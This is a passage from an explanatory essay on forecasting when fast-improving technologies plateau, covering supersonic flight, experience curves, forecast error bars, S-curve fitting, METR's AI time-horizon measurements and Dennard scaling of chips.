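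The old ban still applied in early December 2026. The FAA aims to finish the new rule by mid-2027, along with a separate rule on takeoff and landing noise that manufacturers would need before they could certify an airliner (AIN, 2026). In March, the House of Representatives passed a bill with the same aim.

The XB-1, a small demonstrator from the American company Boom Supersonic, has shown one way to deal with the sonic boom. It broke the sound barrier in January 2025, and within weeks it did so again without an audible boom on the ground. It used a technique called Mach cutoff, which relies on sound travelling faster in the warmer air near the surface. The lower part of the shock wave speeds up, so the wave bends back upward before it reaches the ground. This works only at modest supersonic speeds, because a faster aircraft sends its shock waves down too steeply for them to turn in time.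 Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would cruise at Mach 1.7 over the sea but could fly no faster than about Mach 1.3 using Mach cutoff. That would save a little over an hour and a half on a 4,000-kilometre flight across the United States.

NASA's X-59 weakens the boom through its shape instead. Its nose makes up almost 30 feet of its nearly 100-foot length and staggers the shock waves so that they don't merge. The engine sits on top, where the body shields the ground from its shocks. R&D World's *How NASA designed the X-59 to eliminate the sonic boom* explains that this shape left no room for a forward window, so the pilot watches a screen. The aircraft first flew in October 2025 and first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA (2026). dpa-AFX's *Quiet Supersonic Aircraft X-59 Hits A New Top Speed* (2026) reported that it had reached Mach 1.53 by late September. NASA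 still has to measure the aircraft's sound, then fly it over American towns and ask residents what they think of the noise. Nobody has yet shown that the design works for an aircraft large enough to carry passengers.

The economics have changed less. Rolls-Royce left Boom's Overture project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to supply an engine, so Boom is building its own. It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026. According to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), the core will go first into gas turbines that power AI data centres, a business that Boom hopes will pay for the airliner. The turbines' launch customer, which had ordered $1.25 billion worth, pulled out in September. Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders for the airliner, which would have 60 to 80 seats at business-class fares, but its chief executive conceded in the autumn that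 the aircraft might arrive a year or two after its 2029 target. Fast Company's *Boom Supersonic's flight plan has to be measured in years* gives the planned range as 4,250 miles, so the aircraft would have to refuel to cross the Pacific, where flying faster could save the most time.

Transatlantic flight is the best evidence on how much the law mattered. Supersonic flight over the ocean was always legal, and Concorde flew there for 27 years, yet no manufacturer built a successor, so the ban alone can't explain the stall. The ban did shrink the market over which manufacturers could spread their development costs, which were already high because of the physics. Most of the stall looks economic to me. A better test will come if the ban ends in 2027. If supersonic airliners are still rare in the late 2030s, the law was probably a minor cause.

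### Four causes to look for in computing

A forecaster can check computing for the same causes, and it helps to consider each separately. A legislature can repeal a law and buyers can change their minds, but a physical limit remains until someone finds a way around it.

1. A physical barrier with steeply rising cost. Airliners stopped just below the speed at which drag climbs. For chips, the obvious candidates are heat and the size of atoms. The forecaster needs to know how much more each further gain costs as engineers approach the barrier, since companies usually stop well before the point where progress becomes impossible.

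2. Harmful side effects and the laws they bring. Booms fell on people who weren't on the aircraft, and those people had votes. Data centres affect their neighbours through noise, land use and demand for electricity, and governments may also restrict computing because of what AI systems do with it. A rule of this kind can halt growth far below any physical limit.

3. Satisfied buyers. Most passengers had little use for three more hours. The equivalent question is what customers would pay for the next doubling of computing power. The answer may differ between someone buying a phone, which already does what its owner wants, and a company training AI models.

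4. The rising cost of each generation. Warning signs include longer gaps between generations, smaller gains from each, and fewer companies able to afford the next one. Alach lists ten American aircraft makers that merged into three. Higher costs alone don't stop progress if sales grow as fast, so the forecaster has to compare the cost of a new generation of chips with the revenue it brings in.

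## Estimating how long rapid improvement usually lasts

To estimate how common stalling is, a forecaster needs a large set of technologies chosen without regard to whether they stalled. Several research groups have built such sets from published costs, because cost per unit is one of the few measures that apply to products as different as transistors, ammonia and milk. The closest equivalent for computing is price-performance.

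These collections show how fast costs usually fall and how inaccurate forecasts usually are. They are much less useful for estimating how long costs keep falling, because few of the records cover more than forty years.

### Falling with time or with output

The oldest rule comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane of a given design fell by a constant share each time the total number built doubled:

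C = C₀P^(−w)

C₀ is the cost of the first unit, P is cumulative output, and w determines how steeply the cost falls. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 percent. Wright attributed the savings to workers' growing experience and to better tools. Later researchers applied his formula to products whose designs also changed.

The rival rule is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much the factories produce:

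C = C₀e^(−rt)

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these two formulas and four others on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before a past date and checking its forecast against what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. A formula that combined time and output fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

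The economist Devendra Sahal had explained this kind of near tie in 1979. If cumulative output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 7 percent every year, and no one can tell from the data whether time or output was responsible. Nagy and colleagues found that output grew at a roughly steady rate in almost every series.

Once output stops growing, Moore's law predicts that the cost will keep falling at the old rate, while Wright's law predicts that the decline will slow. In the same example, a factory that freezes its annual output needs 4.3 years for the next doubling of its cumulative total, then 8.7 years, then 17. Under Wright's law, the cost is falling by only about 1 percent a year by the third of these doublings. If Wright's law is right, a market that stops growing is enough to produce something close to a plateau, without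 any physical limit.

Existing data can hardly settle whether costs fall with cumulative output, as Wright's law holds, or simply with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law on 51 products and showed that it can clearly predict better than a time trend only where the growth of output fluctuates a lot, which it rarely does. The test also used actual future output, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Causation may also run the other way, because falling prices attract buyers and so raise output.

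### A ten-year forecast with error bars

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a forecaster should trust a time trend. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm of cost moves by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n whose typical size is K. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year costs start falling again from the new, higher level and don't return to the old trend line.

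The forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error is about

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift. Its effect grows with the length of the forecast and shrinks with more data. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket equals 30 with five past changes and 12.7 with 37, so the longer record cuts the typical error by about a third.

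Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well at almost all horizons.

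Their figures for transistors make a usable example. The series has 38 years of data, so m is 37, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. A forecast for the ten years after the series ends goes like this:

1. The central forecast is a change of 10 × −0.50 = −5 in the logarithm. Since e^5 is about 148, a transistor should end up costing 1/148 as much.
2. With carry-over, the squared error is K²[(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]/(1 + θ²). This comes to 0.0576 × (2.62 × 12.7 − 1.26)/1.40, or about 1.32, and its square root is 1.15.
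3. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 × 1.15 = 2.25 either side of the centre, which is a factor of 9.5. The cost should therefore fall by between 16-fold and 1,400-fold.

On these numbers, the chance that the cost falls at less than half its past rate is about 1.5 percent. DRAM, the standard type of computer memory chip, has nearly the same drift but larger shocks. Its range runs from a 2.5-fold to a 3,200-fold fall in cost, and the chance that its cost falls at less than half the past rate is 11 percent. Across the whole data set, technologies that improve faster also tend to be harder to predict, and DRAM fits this pattern.

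In the model, the chance that transistors get no cheaper in ten years is below one in 10,000. I wouldn't use that as the probability of a plateau, because the model keeps the drift constant forever and so, like the curves that Kott and colleagues fitted to small arms, can't level off. Past changes of trend widened its error bars, but most of the 53 technologies were far from any known physical limit, so the forecast describes what to expect if no new obstacle arises.

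Forecasts that extend past trends have done reasonably well when tested on later data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a case in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014, and the transistor counts of the next four years all fell within their predicted range. In another, experts and statistical models both forecast the costs of six energy technologies, and all the methods tended to predict slower falls than occurred. Farmer and Lafond found a slight bias in the opposite direction for forecasts more than eleven years ahead, with costs falling somewhat less than predicted.

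### Which technologies get into the sample

Both groups chose technologies mainly because data existed, so the collection is odd. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 series, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop just before the oil crisis of 1973 raised the price of raw materials. Most series are short, but American milk has 79 years of data and supplies about a fifth of all the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight made little difference.

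A more serious problem for estimating plateaus is that the study removed 13 of its original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. That makes sense for studying how improving technologies improve. But the study judged each series on its whole length, so it could exclude a technology that got cheaper for ten years and then lost its gains. A forecaster who is still in the first ten years doesn't know whether the gains will last.

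The average drift can also obscure a stall in a series that was not excluded. It depends only on the first and last values, so twenty years of fast improvement followed by ten years of none would look like thirty years of moderate improvement. The product itself also sometimes changes over the period. A television set from 1970 counts as the same unit as one from 1950, although it is much better, which makes progress look slower than it was.

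These studies don't give the most useful base rate, the share of fast-improving technologies that stall within a given number of years. They do give indirect evidence that sudden permanent stops weren't common within twenty years, because a model with constant drift should have done worse than it did if they had been.

### Why computing has been so fast

The speeds in Farmer and Lafond's data differ enormously:

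| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months |
| DRAM | 37 | 36% | 18 months |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| US cars | 21 | 8% | 9 years |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 2% | 35 years |
| US milk | 79 | 2% | 35 years |

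Outside electronic hardware and DNA sequencing, no cost in the sample fell faster than about 12 percent a year. Measures of performance show a similar spread. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports rates from 3 to 65 percent a year across 28 fields of technology, with information technology among the fastest.

In IEEE Spectrum, Smil found that most technologies in energy, materials and transport improve slowly, by 1.5 to 3 percent a year. The efficiency of steam turbines in power stations rose by 1.5 percent a year during the twentieth century, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7 percent a year from 1950 to 2010.

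Slow improvement can last a long time. The light that indoor lighting produces per watt rose 2.6 percent a year from 1881 to 2014, a 30-fold increase. Intercontinental travel improved by 5.6 percent a year and stopped improving after 58 years. Much faster improvement can also last for decades, as transistors got cheaper by 39 percent a year for almost four decades.

Basnet and Magee try to explain the differences from the way engineers design things. In their model, inventors in every field draw on one shared pool of working ideas, which grows at a rate K because people combine old ideas into new ones. A field's own rate of improvement is

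K_J = A × K/d

Here d is the number of parts that a change to one part affects, including the part itself. A change helps only if the whole product gets better, so changes that affect more parts fail more often. An engineer who alters one part of an engine may upset its weight, heat and vibration. Chips are easier to divide into parts that don't affect each other, because they carry information and little power.

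In the equation, A measures how strongly performance depends on size. The capacity of a blast furnace grows with its volume, while its cost grows roughly with its surface area, so a furnace 10 percent larger in each direction gives about 10 percent more capacity per dollar. Chips improve as their features shrink, and the effect is much stronger. Shrinking every feature by 10 percent fits 23 percent more transistors into the same area and lets each one switch 11 percent faster, which together give 37 percent more computation. A is 1 for the furnace and 3 for the chip.

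In an invented example, the pool of ideas grows by 10 percent a year. A chip with an A of 3 and a d of 1 then improves by about 30 percent a year. A furnace with an A of 1 and a d of 3 draws on the same ideas but improves by only about 3 percent a year, a ninth of the chip's rate.

This is a plausible account of why computing has been exceptional, though Basnet and Magee present it as a model that still needs independent tests. In their model, chips have a high A because of shrinking, so the advantage lasts only as long as engineers can keep shrinking them. Part of the advantage has already gone, because clock speeds are nearly flat and shrinking now brings more transistors but little extra speed. That lowers A from about 3 to about 2, which reduces the predicted rate of improvement by a third.

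Rapid improvement can also end because the supply of ideas runs out. Basnet and Magee simulated combining ten basic ideas, with each idea allowed only once in any combination. Growth was exponential at first and then stopped, because ten ideas allow only 1,023 combinations. It resumed when science added new basic ideas. In runs that began with five basic ideas and received new ones slowly, progress came in bursts separated by stagnation.

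### Jumps and long waits

Some researchers think real technologies mostly look like those last runs. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) followed 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, printers and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale. In their model, Step And Wait, performance stays flat between jumps. They used it to estimate the size of each jump and the wait before it.

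| Technology | Measure | Typical jump | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | Light per watt | 1.12-fold | 19.7 years |
| Gas-discharge lamps | Light per watt | 1.3-fold | 14.0 years |
| LED lamps | Light per watt | 1.4-fold | 3.6 years |
| Magnetic storage | Data per unit of area | 1.4-fold | 1.3 years |
| Fibre optics | Transfer speed | 9-fold | 1.9 years |

Sood and colleagues then held back the last five years of data and tried to predict them. An exponential trend had a median error of 0.45 on their logarithmic scale, compared with 0.24 for predicting no change and 0.20 for Step And Wait. Adding information such as the number of competing technologies reduced the exponential trend's error to 0.30, which was still worse than predicting no change.

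This seems to contradict Farmer and Lafond because the two groups measured different things over different time spans. The best product on sale stays the same until somebody launches a better one, while the average cost of a product can fall a little every month as factories waste less material and more of them adopt a good method. If a technology typically goes five years between jumps, a forecast of no change will often be right for the next five years but will miss several jumps over twenty.

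Small, frequent jumps also look like a smooth curve when plotted over a long period. Magnetic storage improved in steps, but with one step every 15 months, a thirty-year chart would show a fairly steady climb. Sood and colleagues make the same point about their own model. An exponential trend can therefore summarize several decades well but still be little help in predicting the next product.

A technology can go many years without improving and still not have reached a plateau. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lighting did not improve for almost 20 years, while a rival, the arc lamp, improved every few years and overtook it. A large improvement then put gas discharge back in front, so anyone who had declared a plateau after fifteen years would have been wrong.

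The more often a technology has jumped forward in the past, the shorter a pause has to be to suggest that something has changed. If jumps arrive at random with an average wait of w years, the chance of seeing none for t years is e^(−t/w). The chance of five years without a jump is about 70 percent for gas-discharge lamps but about 2 percent for magnetic storage, so a pause of that length would be unremarkable for the lamps and strong evidence of a change for storage.

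### Guessing from age alone

There is also a way to put a number on a trend's future without knowing anything except its age. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

T/(T + t)

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of this rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. If he was visiting at a random moment in the Wall's life, there was a 50 percent chance that he was in the middle half of that life. The Wall would then last between a third of its current age and three times its current age longer, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, by the physicist Carlton Caves, recounts the story.

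Alexander applies the rule to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He dates the current run of progress from about 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under the rule, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/9, or about 22 percent. He offers this only as a default for people who reject every detailed model of AI progress, and he says understanding the process is better.

The result depends on what "about as long as it already has" means. Alexander calls the rule Lindy's law and states it as an average, but his 22 percent comes from a version in which the trend has an even chance of doubling its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from other civilisations might last, defines the law by the average remaining lifetime. If that average equals the trend's present age, T, the chance of lasting t more years becomes (T/(T + t))². The chance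 of ending within two years then rises to 40 percent.

A choice that matters even more is which trend to count and when it began. These are the rule's answers for computing at the end of 2026:

| Trend | Start | Age | Chance of ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar, across all types of machine | 1900 | 126 years | 93% |
| Moore's law | 1965 | 61 years | 86% |
| Moore's law at the two-year pace | 1975 | 51 years | 84% |
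| Fivefold yearly growth in the training compute of language models | 2020 | 6 years | 38% |

The rule also requires that the trend is still going and that we are asking at a random moment. Some people deny that Moore's law is still going. People also tend to ask whether a trend is about to end when they have seen signs that it is slowing.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) identifies a deeper flaw. Gott's argument is correct for someone who knows a thing exists but not how old it is. Once they learn its age, T, the chance that it lasts t more years is S(T + t)/S(T), where S(x) is the share of comparable things that last at least x years. This equals Gott's formula only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, so that half of the things that reach any age go on to reach twice that age. The rule fails for human lifespans, since it would give a woman of 80 an even chance of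 reaching 160. Caves concludes that it is suitable only for things with no identifiable time scale.

Moore's law has a physical limit. A current AI chip has roughly 200 million transistors per square millimetre, and a square millimetre of silicon has about 7 × 10^12 atoms on its surface, or about 35,000 for each transistor. The number of transistors in a single layer could therefore double about fifteen times before each was the size of one atom. At one doubling every two years, that would happen in about 2056. The rule gives Moore's law a 67 percent chance of lasting that long (its current age of 61 years divided by its age of 91 in 2056), although a working transistor needs many atoms, so the shrinking would have to stop well before then. Engineers can also stack transistors in layers, but the number of layers would have to double every two years to keep up the pace.

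## Why fitting a curve does not reveal the ceiling

Counting atoms gives a rough upper limit for transistor density without any data on past growth. Forecasters often have no such figure, so they fit an S-curve to past growth and take the ceiling from the fit. This fails when they most need it, because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about where it will flatten.

### The arithmetic of the logistic curve

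The logistic curve is

x(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here x is the quantity, K is its ceiling, r is its early growth rate, and m is the midpoint, the date when x reaches half of K. The growth rate at any moment is

r(1 − x/K)

While x is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. At 10 percent of the ceiling, the relative growth rate is only a tenth lower than at the start. The table shows a quantity that doubles every two years early on, so r is about 0.35 a year.

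| Share of ceiling | Current doubling time | Time until midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 25% | 2.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 90% | 20 years | 6.3 years ago |

If a quantity follows a logistic curve and at first doubles every 2.0 years, its doubling time is still only about 2.2 years when it reaches 10 percent of its ceiling. Ordinary scatter in the data easily hides that difference. Yet the quantity is then only about six years from half its ceiling, and about six years after that it has almost stopped growing.

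Even a forecaster who measures the slowdown perfectly has to assume a type of S-curve. The Gompertz curve, a common alternative to the logistic, has a growth rate of c × ln(K/x), where c is a constant, so it slows more gradually. Suppose a quantity has risen tenfold and its growth rate has fallen over that time. The two curves give these ceilings, as multiples of today's level:

| Fall in growth rate | Logistic ceiling | Gompertz ceiling |
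|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 10^19 |
| 10% | 9 | 1 billion |
| 25% | 3.7 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 10 |

The estimates differ by more than a factor of about five until growth has halved, and by then the slowdown is obvious without a fitted curve.

### The Air Force's speed curve

One famous extrapolation left out any ceiling and was right for a while. Kelly tells the story in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, relying on Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*. In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest air vehicles to date. New aircraft took so long to develop that the generals wanted to know what to fund. The speed record had risen from 6.8 kilometres per hour in 1903 to 60 in 1905 and 1,215 by the end of 1953.

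When the planners extended the curve, it reached orbital speed within four years, and the Moon seemed possible soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. Broderick says this was about a third of a century earlier than enthusiasts such as Arthur C. Clarke had expected.

The forecast must have depended heavily on the choice of curve. The speeds Kelly lists rose about 20-fold from 1905 to 1953, doubling every eleven years. An exponential curve at that rate would not have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 kilometres per hour, until around 2003, so the planners must have drawn a steeper curve or included faster vehicles, such as rockets.

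The trend ended in 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 40,000 kilometres per hour. No crew has gone much faster since. Stross's extension of the trend to Jupiter in 1982 shows how wrong the same method soon became. Going faster had become very expensive and governments had little reason to pay for it, but a chart of speeds could not have shown that. People also retell the earlier forecast because it came true, so it is poor evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

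### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Rockets, not aircraft, reached orbital speed. When new technologies keep taking over from old ones like this, their S-curves can add up to one long exponential.

Suppose each technology in a series has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before, and a new one takes over every five years. Each technology improves quickly, slows and flattens, but the best available performance still rises tenfold every five years, or doubles every year and a half. The pace of the long trend depends on how much higher each ceiling is and how often a successor arrives. Kurzweil's record of calculations per dollar fits this pattern.

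The long trend continues only while people keep inventing successors. If the sixth technology in the example never arrives, growth stops at the fifth one's ceiling, but the data up to that point are the same either way.

Growth can also speed up within a single technology. According to Kelly, IBM held improvements in hard disk density to about 25 percent a year from 1956 to 1991. Smaller competitors began improving faster, IBM raised its target to 60 percent, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling every year. A curve fitted in 1990 to more than thirty years of steady growth would have badly underestimated growth over the next decade.

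### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

In 2026, researchers had the same argument about AI, and new models soon tested their forecasts. The argument was about the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses an estimate instead.
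2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people a time t: p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).
4. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which p is one half.

The exponent β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. This curve is also logistic, but it describes how one model's success varies with task length rather than growth over time.

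The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

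### A plateau forecast from the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper.

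A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. METR's estimates for o3 and Grok 4, two models released close to the midpoint, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and four hours.

Ge and her co-authors also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their model, a time horizon is

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂R)

B is the ability of the base model, which comes mostly from its size and training data. R is the extra ability from training the model to reason step by step before it answers, and it is zero for models without that training. B and R each follow a logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each counts. Because the two parts multiply, progress in reasoning can keep the total rising after base ability has flattened. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's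 exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off, assuming no new breakthrough.

They compared five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's estimates. They don't give a unit, but the errors must be in minutes, because the horizons were at most about three hours.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
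| Two components, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic looks far better than the rest, mainly because of how the table counts errors. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 2.7 minutes when METR measured 5.4, and gives GPT-5 131 minutes when METR measured 138. The curve is wrong by a factor of two for GPT-4 and by only 5 percent for GPT-5. If errors are measured in minutes and squared, the GPT-5 error counts nearly seven times as much as the GPT-4 error. If they are measured in logarithms, which treat errors as ratios, and then squared, the GPT-4 error counts more than 170 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

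The last few models largely determine the fit whether the errors are in minutes or hours, and the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 hardly counts. A logarithmic scale is the natural one for testing exponential growth, because it turns that growth into a straight line. METR fitted its curve on a logarithmic scale, which put the curve at a disadvantage in a table scored in minutes. Of the five curves, Ge and her co-authors fitted only the single logistic by minimising the error that the table reports.

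They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they had too few models to test the curves on data they hadn't used for fitting, and that nobody has confirmed that the two components multiply. They also call continued exponential growth plausible. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

### What later models scored

METR had already put one model above the fitted ceiling. In December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15, and estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under two hours to 21 hours. Estimates for newer models were soon much higher. Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last comes from Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

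| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours |

The single logistic was therefore wrong almost immediately. The two-component forecast did better but was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a little over six hours by July 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored twice that in February. METR's original seven-month trend was also too low, so these results are evidence against an early plateau, but they don't show that the old exponential was right.

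METR revised its estimates in early 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. The revised doubling times correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. A forecaster who extends the trend has to choose between these rates, and the resulting forecasts differ greatly within two years.

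### How far to trust the horizon

The newest models are close to the limit of what the 228 tasks can measure. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Its uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few hard tasks, it would be hard to tell if models stopped improving at that level, and models that were still improving could appear to have stalled.

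The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while one plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal ratios may not mean equal progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was in this easy range, so the horizon probably exaggerates progress in those years. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that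 no existing scale measures AI ability in equal steps, so whether ability is growing exponentially or levelling off depends partly on the units.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against answers that a computer checks.

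Horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on its own research tasks rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Putting those rates into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which still implies a doubling about every five months. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

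### Plateaus that forecasters expected too early

Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is partly a reply to Ge and her co-authors. It puts their forecast first in a list of premature predictions of a plateau. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. The World Energy Outlook repeatedly forecast that the growth in solar power would level off, but growth continued. Alexander thinks anyone who predicts a plateau should either model its causes or fall back on the T/(T + t) rule.

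He picked these cases because the forecasters had all erred in the same direction, so the cases don't show which error is more common. The people who predicted flying cars in the 1950s erred in the opposite direction.

There is also a reasonable case for drawing the bend even when its position is uncertain. An exponential will eventually be wrong, and a chart that rises off the page encourages people to plan as if growth had no end. A forecaster who draws a ceiling has to explain where it is, and others can then criticise the explanation. The usual reply is that a model only needs to work over a limited range. Engineers treat a spring's force as proportional to its stretch, although any spring will deform if pulled far enough. But engineers generally know how far they can pull. Forecasters who use an exponential can offer something similar by giving a date beyond which they don't trust it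 and naming what they expect to end the growth.

### Where a ceiling can come from

In an epidemic, the size of the population sets the ceiling, and a doctor can look that up on the first day. The early case count shows how fast the disease is spreading, but not how many people live in the town. For other trends, too, a useful estimate of the ceiling has to come from knowing what drives the growth and what could run out.

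In AI, forecasters can see part of the coming supply of computing power, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why performance improves so regularly as models get larger. METR looked for obstacles directly during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks, though the published study was heavily redacted. This finding is better evidence about the next year than about the ceiling, since an obstacle that doesn't matter today may matter when training runs are a hundred times larger.

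Chips are easier to analyse because their physics is well understood. In 1967 Moore asked Carver Mead what theoretical limits miniaturisation would face. According to Kelly, Mead calculated that a chip's efficiency would rise with the cube of the reduction in size. This gave engineers a physical reason to expect improvement to continue.

Experts who understand the causes can still misjudge a ceiling if they overlook a way around it. Mark Kryder, chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, told Kelly in 2009 that flash memory would hit a barrier well before hard drives. Manufacturers then began stacking flash cells in layers, and the largest flash drives now hold several times as much data as the largest hard drives.

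## Checking how close chips are to physical limits

A transistor switches on when a voltage on its gate, an electrode on a thin layer of insulation, lets current flow through the silicon underneath. To pass on a signal, the transistor has to charge and later discharge the gates of the next transistors and the wires leading to them. Each cycle uses about CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C, the capacitance, is the charge the gates and wires hold per volt.

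In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what would happen if engineers shrank all of a transistor's dimensions by one factor and lowered its voltage by the same factor. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019) sets out his rules. A shrink to 0.7 times the old size, roughly one generation of chips, has these effects:

| Property | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Length, width and thickness of insulation | 0.7 |
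| Voltage, current and capacitance | 0.7 |
| Time to switch | 0.7 |
| Area | 0.49 |
| Energy per switch (CV²) | 0.34 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 |

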